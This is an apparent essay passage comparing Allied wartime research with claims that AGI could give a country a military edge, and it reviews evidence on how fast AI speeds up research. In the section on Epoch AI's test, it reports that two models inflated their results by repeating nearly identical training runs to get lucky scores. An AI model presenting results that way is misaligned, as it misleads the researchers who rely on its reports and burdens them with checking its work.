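The factor of ten is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues treat AI's effect on military science as a major uncertainty. They cite Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but also a warning from the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan that scientists may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it. Even if the science moved ten times faster, a navy would still have to build the new sensors and spread them across an ocean.

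### A single weapon or a stream of them

A different concern is that AGI might produce a wonder weapon, a single new weapon expected to decide a war by itself. Mitre (2025) listed this first in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to the US Senate on behalf of RAND, a policy research organisation. He asked what the government would do if a company announced an AI model equal to a million of the best programmers. Such a model might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike".

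Mitre lists a general shift in the balance of power as a separate problem. This shift would come from many countries adopting AGI on a large scale and might change, for example, whether forces find it easier to hide or to find one another.

A cyber strike would depend on surprise and would lose much of its value once the enemy repaired the weaknesses it exploited. A research advantage would still be useful after that, because the leader would be working on something else. Aschenbrenner expects both, and suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had used those systems to design and build new weapons.

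The Allied record is much better evidence about a research advantage than about a wonder weapon. The atomic bomb was the closest thing to a wonder weapon in the Second World War, and Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready.

### Research labour and the choice of problems

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Pruet and colleagues base their argument on OSRD, the wartime American research agency. Aschenbrenner's historical examples include the start of the atomic age and the Gulf War, and Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest parallel. They discuss several parts of the innovation cycle, but they do not make the comparisons with Allied science that follow.

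The closest match is in research labour. OSRD could easily get money but not trained people, and it fought to keep its scientists out of the draft. With AGI, the number of researchers would depend on computer chips and electricity. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power could make discoveries decisively faster, but leave the question open. They also suggest measuring how long a government would take to redirect the country's computers to national purposes in an emergency. Frank Jewett's 1940 survey of colleges and universities did something similar for scientists.

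AGI might also help choose problems. The best wartime analysts found questions that officers had not asked, often by reading more combat reports than any officer had time for. An AI system could read all of them. But it would need access, which the US Navy refused even to its own research coordinator.

Some choices depend on values as well as facts. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI cannot work out the one best health care system, because people disagree about who should benefit. He thinks such disagreement matters less in national security. But the British dispute over whether bombers should attack Germany or protect convoys was partly about values, since the two missions had no common measure of success.

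### Testing and production

AGI could make testing much faster for some inventions. An AI system can try out hacking software thousands of times on a computer, but a radar has to be tested physically, because it must withstand rain and rough handling and be usable by tired crews. Building and testing a prototype of the SCR-584, the American gun-laying radar, took longer than the laboratory research.

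Faster research might achieve little by itself. If AI had done the eight months of laboratory research on the same radar instantly, the radar would still have needed another 32 months to reach combat, so the whole cycle would have been only 1.25 times as fast. In the example of North and South, where the advantage was the square of the ratio of speeds, that would give an advantage of about 1.6 to one, compared with 100 to one for a cycle ten times as fast.

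AI researchers could also work on many more projects at once, which would produce more designs but wouldn't finish any of them sooner. Every design would still need materials, a factory and a trained crew.

Engineering, production and training all take time after somebody has an idea, so Fearon similarly thinks the most important military advantage from AGI may go to the country that uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient. Doing so would depend on political and organisational skill as well as on AI. His view fits the wartime record, in which Germany quickly copied the British magnetron but struggled to make it in quantity.

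Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics too, after which robot factories would multiply and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If he is right, production would stop being a separate limit. But this is an extra assumption, and existing factories would have to build the first robots. The leader might therefore have its greatest research advantage before it could build much of what it had designed.

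A delay in production would not necessarily remove the lead. If both countries need 32 months to field a new weapon, the leader in the earlier example still gets it 22 months before its rival. But production would limit how many weapons the leader has in those 22 months. The Rad Lab's handmade radars also reached the field early, but there were only enough for a few units.

### Counter-innovation

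Weisiger's main objection is that enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's most important target, and modern firepower is so heavy that few systems would last long on the battlefield. An army using AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment, and the speed of resupply would limit what it could achieve.

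He also doubts that superior intelligence would bring easy victories. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two roads, even the most intelligent defender will guess the right one only half the time. Real commanders make themselves unpredictable in other ways, so even the best plan remains a gamble. An AGI might also have blind spots, and a determined enemy would look for them.

The objection that an enemy will develop countermeasures is much stronger against a wonder weapon than against a research advantage. In the Bay of Biscay, Germany countered the first airborne radar, but the British were already developing centimetric radar. A country with faster research could likewise have its next device ready when the enemy countered the last one.

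This advantage holds only if new devices arrive faster than rivals can counter them. Germany countered Window, the foil strips that confused its radar, in about a month just by changing its fighter tactics. If a rival can counter a device in a month and each new one takes 32 months to reach the forces, faster research won't help much.

Cyber weapons are a partial exception, because copying software takes almost no time. Weisiger accepts that AGI might do best there, but he points out that militaries can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, which is called air-gapping. He says an AGI would have no reliable way around this. However, the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet, so air-gapping reduces the risk but does not remove it.

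### Nuclear deterrence

No country had nuclear weapons until the last weeks of the Second World War. Today several of the countries most likely to compete over AGI have them, which is probably the largest difference between the two cases.

Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To invade safely, the country would need to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons first or build an almost perfect defence against them. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the United States' population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

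Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

Fearon replies that such an attack would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. If 1,000 independent steps each work 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Adding backups would improve the odds, but planners could not be sure by how much, and a single surviving missile might destroy a city. The defender could also make the attack harder with decoys or by hiding bombs in unexpected places. Fearon mentions moving missile submarines into large lakes, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

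This is a convincing argument against a war of conquest between nuclear powers, but it does not rule out smaller gains. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country defeat a non-nuclear one, or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also accepts that AGI could weaken nuclear forces as countries now deploy them, and that restoring them could be dangerous and expensive.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that leaders may act on what they think a rival's AGI can do. A government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might attack first.

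### Getting armed forces to use it

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. He compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

The wartime evidence supports Mitre's view. The US Navy suffered heavy losses around Guadalcanal despite its better radar, while the RAF had practised interceptions before it had any radar for them. Mitre advised the Senate that the people who would use AI in operations should start experimenting with it now, which is close to what the RAF did.

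AGI might make its own adoption easier. It could train crews and write manuals, and it could operate some equipment itself, so fewer people would have to learn new skills. Installing and maintaining thousands of radar sets took a large part of the Rad Lab's effort, and AGI could probably do much of the equivalent work.

AGI would have more trouble with the politics. Fearon describes how a new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people with different information and interests. Better analysis doesn't always settle disputes between them, as Patrick Blackett found when he tried to shift bombers from raids on Germany to the Atlantic. A government could avoid some of these disputes by letting AI make more of the decisions, but it would then have to trust the AI with them.

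### When rivals have AGI too

If both countries speed up their innovation cycles by the same factor, neither gains on the other. In the example of North and South, the ratio between the cycles is the same whether they last six and twelve months or six and twelve days. New devices would appear and become obsolete much faster.

Fearon guesses that AGI would then favour the defence. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting make them easier to hit. AGI might also let each side break into the other's computer systems, and commanders who could not trust their own equipment might be slower to start a complicated attack.

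The leader's inventions might also be harder to keep secret. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way of sending coded messages without first sharing a secret key, years before outside researchers published it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a capable AI could rediscover technical secrets like this without spying. A rival could then catch up without capturing a device, whereas Germany learned about the H2S radar from a captured set.

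But AI could also make new work harder to detect. Outsiders can see little of a discovery made inside a data centre, and much of the delay in wartime countermeasures came from not knowing what the enemy had. It is hard to say whether AI would shorten such delays or lengthen them overall.

A country that is behind may also attack the leader rather than wait. Pruet and colleagues compare two simple cases. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it can live with being somewhat behind. If the benefits arrive suddenly and could be decisive, it may prefer to attack the leader's AI programme before the leader gains them. The Allies did not face this problem in the same form, since Germany was already at war with Britain when the Rad Lab opened.

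### Learning without a war

Combat taught the Allies things they would have struggled to learn otherwise. Aircrews, for example, did not know how badly they were aiming their depth charges until they saw photographs of real attacks. In peacetime, a country with AGI would have no such record of how its newest weapons performed against a serious opponent.

Simulations could fill part of the gap. But Fearon points out that every simulation of an untried operation depends on assumptions, and that without real results it is very difficult to tell whether an AI's forecasts are better than older ones or badly misleading. Wartime planners, for example, set depth charges to explode too deep based on a theory that seemed reasonable.

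Exercises can reveal a lot, as they did for the RAF before the war, and countries can learn from other countries' wars. The fighting in Ukraine has shown how drones and jamming work in practice. But these lessons come slowly and apply mostly to weapons that already exist. Research might get years ahead of anyone's knowledge of what works in battle.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Politicians usually compare large AI programmes with the Manhattan Project. The main American example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the order that created it, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared its scale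 with that of the Apollo programme.

Gross and Sampat argue that people often use the Manhattan Project as a comparison when OSRD as a whole would be a better one. The first two columns of answers in the table are based on their account, and the last extends it to the use of AGI for military research.

| Question | Manhattan Project and Apollo | OSRD | Military research with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
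| Is there one specific technology to build? | Yes | No | No |
| Who are the users? | A single customer | Many parts of the armed forces | Many parts of the armed forces |
| Do users have to change how they work? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do private firms have a large role in putting it to use? | No | No | Probably |

Building AGI looks more like the Manhattan Project, because it means concentrating money and expertise on one very difficult goal. But OSRD is a better comparison for the claim about military advantage, which concerns what happens after AGI is built, when it works on many problems at once.

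The Genesis Mission also looks more like OSRD than the Manhattan Project. The order required the energy secretary to list at least 20 national challenges, in fields from biotechnology to semiconductors, and review the list every year. It also called for a shared computing platform, a survey of robotic laboratories, and partnerships with universities and companies. By July 2026 officials had selected nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department's later notice, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), describes twelve more awards, worth $159 million, for work that includes fusion power, enzymes, rare earths and radiation-resistant microchips.

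Its goal, according to the launch statement published by NETL, a government energy laboratory, is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. That is much more modest than the gain the AGI argument assumes. If productivity rose steadily to that level, the country would get about 14 years' worth of research in ten years, compared with 100 years' worth in Pruet and colleagues' undersea example.

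The mission also has less freedom over money than Vannevar Bush had. Roosevelt paid for Bush's committee from his own discretionary budget, while the mission Trump ordered depends on funding from Congress. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports contributions from several agencies. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

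Gross and Sampat also warn against copying OSRD too closely. They think its methods suit an acute crisis with many urgent problems, and Bush himself urged caution about using wartime methods in peacetime. Research is also far more widespread now. OSRD could draw on dozens of capable universities, while the United States today has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of firms that do research. Political divisions could also make a central programme harder to run.

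Gross and Sampat use the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, followed the model of the Manhattan Project and produced vaccines quickly. But they point out that there was no equivalent for tests, treatments or safety in schools. An agency like OSRD might have covered more of these problems, though it would have had to persuade millions of private users rather than a few armed services.

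Ownership also makes OSRD's methods harder to apply to AI. OSRD paid for most of its contractors' war research and secured the government's right to use the results. Private companies now develop the most capable AI with their own money. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, compared with about $140 billion for all the Defense Department's research, development and testing in 2025. A government that wanted to use AGI as Bush used the universities would first have to reach an agreement with the companies that owned it.

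## Which parts of the innovation cycle does AI speed up today?

AI speeds up research most clearly when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. Its effect on the other steps of the innovation cycle is smaller or harder to measure. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies and civilian science, because armed forces publish much less about their research.

### Finding a problem

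Scientists already ask AI what to work on. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million messages between 1,819 academic scientists and ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked AI to propose one. Those developing a particular question usually supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. We can't tell from the messages whether the suggestions led to better research.

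METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested this kind of judgement more directly by asking models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

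At the companies that build these models, people also still choose which problems to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's staff set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

### Completing research tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length means the time a skilled person would need, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than how long the model takes. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon is h hours today and the trend continues, it would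 be h × 2^(t/3.6) hours after t months, or about ten times as long after a year.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the number of hours. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

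Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

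Models do worse on companies' everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its AI agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates suggest a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The comparison is rough because the tasks are so different. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent success and finds that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

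The success rate also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. In Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. Even so, OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so a low score from early 2026 may already be out of date.

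### Choosing experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. A model was given one of eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The model described an experiment, and a second AI wrote the code, ran it on a single advanced chip and reported the result. The first model then designed the next experiment, and the cycle repeated for up to 40 hours of chip time.

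Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a likely range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

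The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months. The models have therefore improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

The problems were easier than much real research because each had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of this drop, and the experts might also have done worse without the scoring method.

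Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' solutions didn't contain one either and mostly combined known methods, so the test may have given nobody much reason to invent a new component.

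### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which the model had to come up with a new training method. The target was a method people had recently developed that lets an AI learn from its own mistakes. The two models in the main test, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

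GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. It achieved 35 per cent by a more generous count, which excludes how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose a method improves nothing, so its scores vary randomly around the old average, with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher runs it ten times and reports only the best score, the method will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average. Somebody would have to check every result from such a model, which would use up some of the time it saves.

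Newer models couldn't fully match the human method either, even though they had probably learned about it from their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks. However, the test covered only one invention, so it doesn't show how often AI would succeed at others.

### The overall effect on AI research

The best evidence of a faster overall pace comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders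 can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a similar number from a small experiment on a single task. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

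### From research to use

In other sciences, people are producing ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At that rate, 40 hours of work would take about 33, so a scientist could do about 21 per cent more in the same week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

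These are scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI. But Codreanu and colleagues also report that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and checking, a less flattering result for AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

Software has a similar bottleneck even though it needs no laboratory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If activity rose by the full 180 per cent, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products or made each release better, but downloads did not rise to match, so users didn't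 seem to be getting much more out of it.

A new weapon also has to go through production and training, but none of these studies measured whether AI speeds up either.

### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptography is the closest current example of invention and response, and it needs almost no physical production. A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Large quantum computers could forge most of today's signatures, so the US government has been looking for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review.

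In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. Breaking a scheme with n bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root. Going from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which no computer could finish, to about 2 × 10¹⁹, which a large computer cluster could.

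HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). They could act so quickly because nobody was using HAWK yet. If it had been protecting bank cards and government computers, replacing it in every system could have taken years. Withdrawing a scheme is also much easier than designing a secure replacement.

Mathematical results can spread quickly because anyone can check a proof without building anything. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal model on lattice cryptography, the family that includes HAWK. One describes a new attack using a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice schemes. Software had already checked the proofs. A panel of cryptographers judged that the attack did not break the two main US lattice standards, and on 3 December NIST, the US standards agency,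 said it remained confident in them.

These papers are also evidence that AI can have new ideas, despite the Epoch AI result. A proof either works or fails, but testing a training method takes many expensive experiments whose results depend partly on luck.

Defenders could respond to these attacks because Anthropic published them. Britain's cybersecurity agency has said there are also unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). If a government found such an attack and kept it secret, its targets might not know they needed to respond, just as U-boat crews did not know about centimetric radar.

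### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly armies can counter physical weapons. Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Congress in March 2024 that Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent after six weeks. That May, the Washington Post reported on Ukrainian assessments of a slower fall, to below 10 per cent over several months. Even the slower estimate is within the range of response times to radar in the Second World War.

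Jamming can also cut the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. AI on the drone can steer it over the last stretch without the link, once the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a rate of 15 per cent, but fewer than two at 75 per cent, so the software can increase hits as much as building several times as many drones would.

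Another answer to radio jamming needed no AI. Both sides flew drones that unwound a thin optical cable behind them and sent their signals through it, so jammers could not block them. The cable limited where a drone could go, but it had cost far less to develop than the jammers.

AI also depends on what armies learn in the field. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone video, which developers could use to train AI.

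These examples show that AI made drones better, but not whether it shortened the time needed to develop the next response to the enemy. They also predate the strongest current models. Small workshops could already modify cheap drones within weeks, so faster research would have saved less time there than in a programme that takes years.

### The American lead over China

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Jaffe and Sherburn left three Chinese models out of their trend because none was at the frontier when it came out. The real gap may be larger, since the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

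A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose China is six months behind and time horizons double every 3.6 months. The American horizon would be about 3.2 times as long, or 27 hours compared with 8.5. If horizons doubled only once a year, a six-month lead would make it 1.4 times as long.

The United States has a larger advantage in computing. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't show the ratio between the countries' total computing power, though. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

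Better methods can partly make up for having less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing AI developers need to reach a given level of performance falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing could match the rival's current model in about 15 months. This assumes that the weaker country learns every new method immediately, and by then the rival would have a newer model.

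How long the lead lasts therefore depends partly on how well companies keep secrets. The human training method in Epoch AI's test had been published in a paper, and new models had probably learned it before Owen and Bye finished writing up their results. Anthropic, by contrast, told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

I expect the American lead in computing to outlast the lead in methods, because China can't learn to build a chip factory just by reading a paper, as it can with a method. But China is building its own supply of chips. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's latest chips were already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode.
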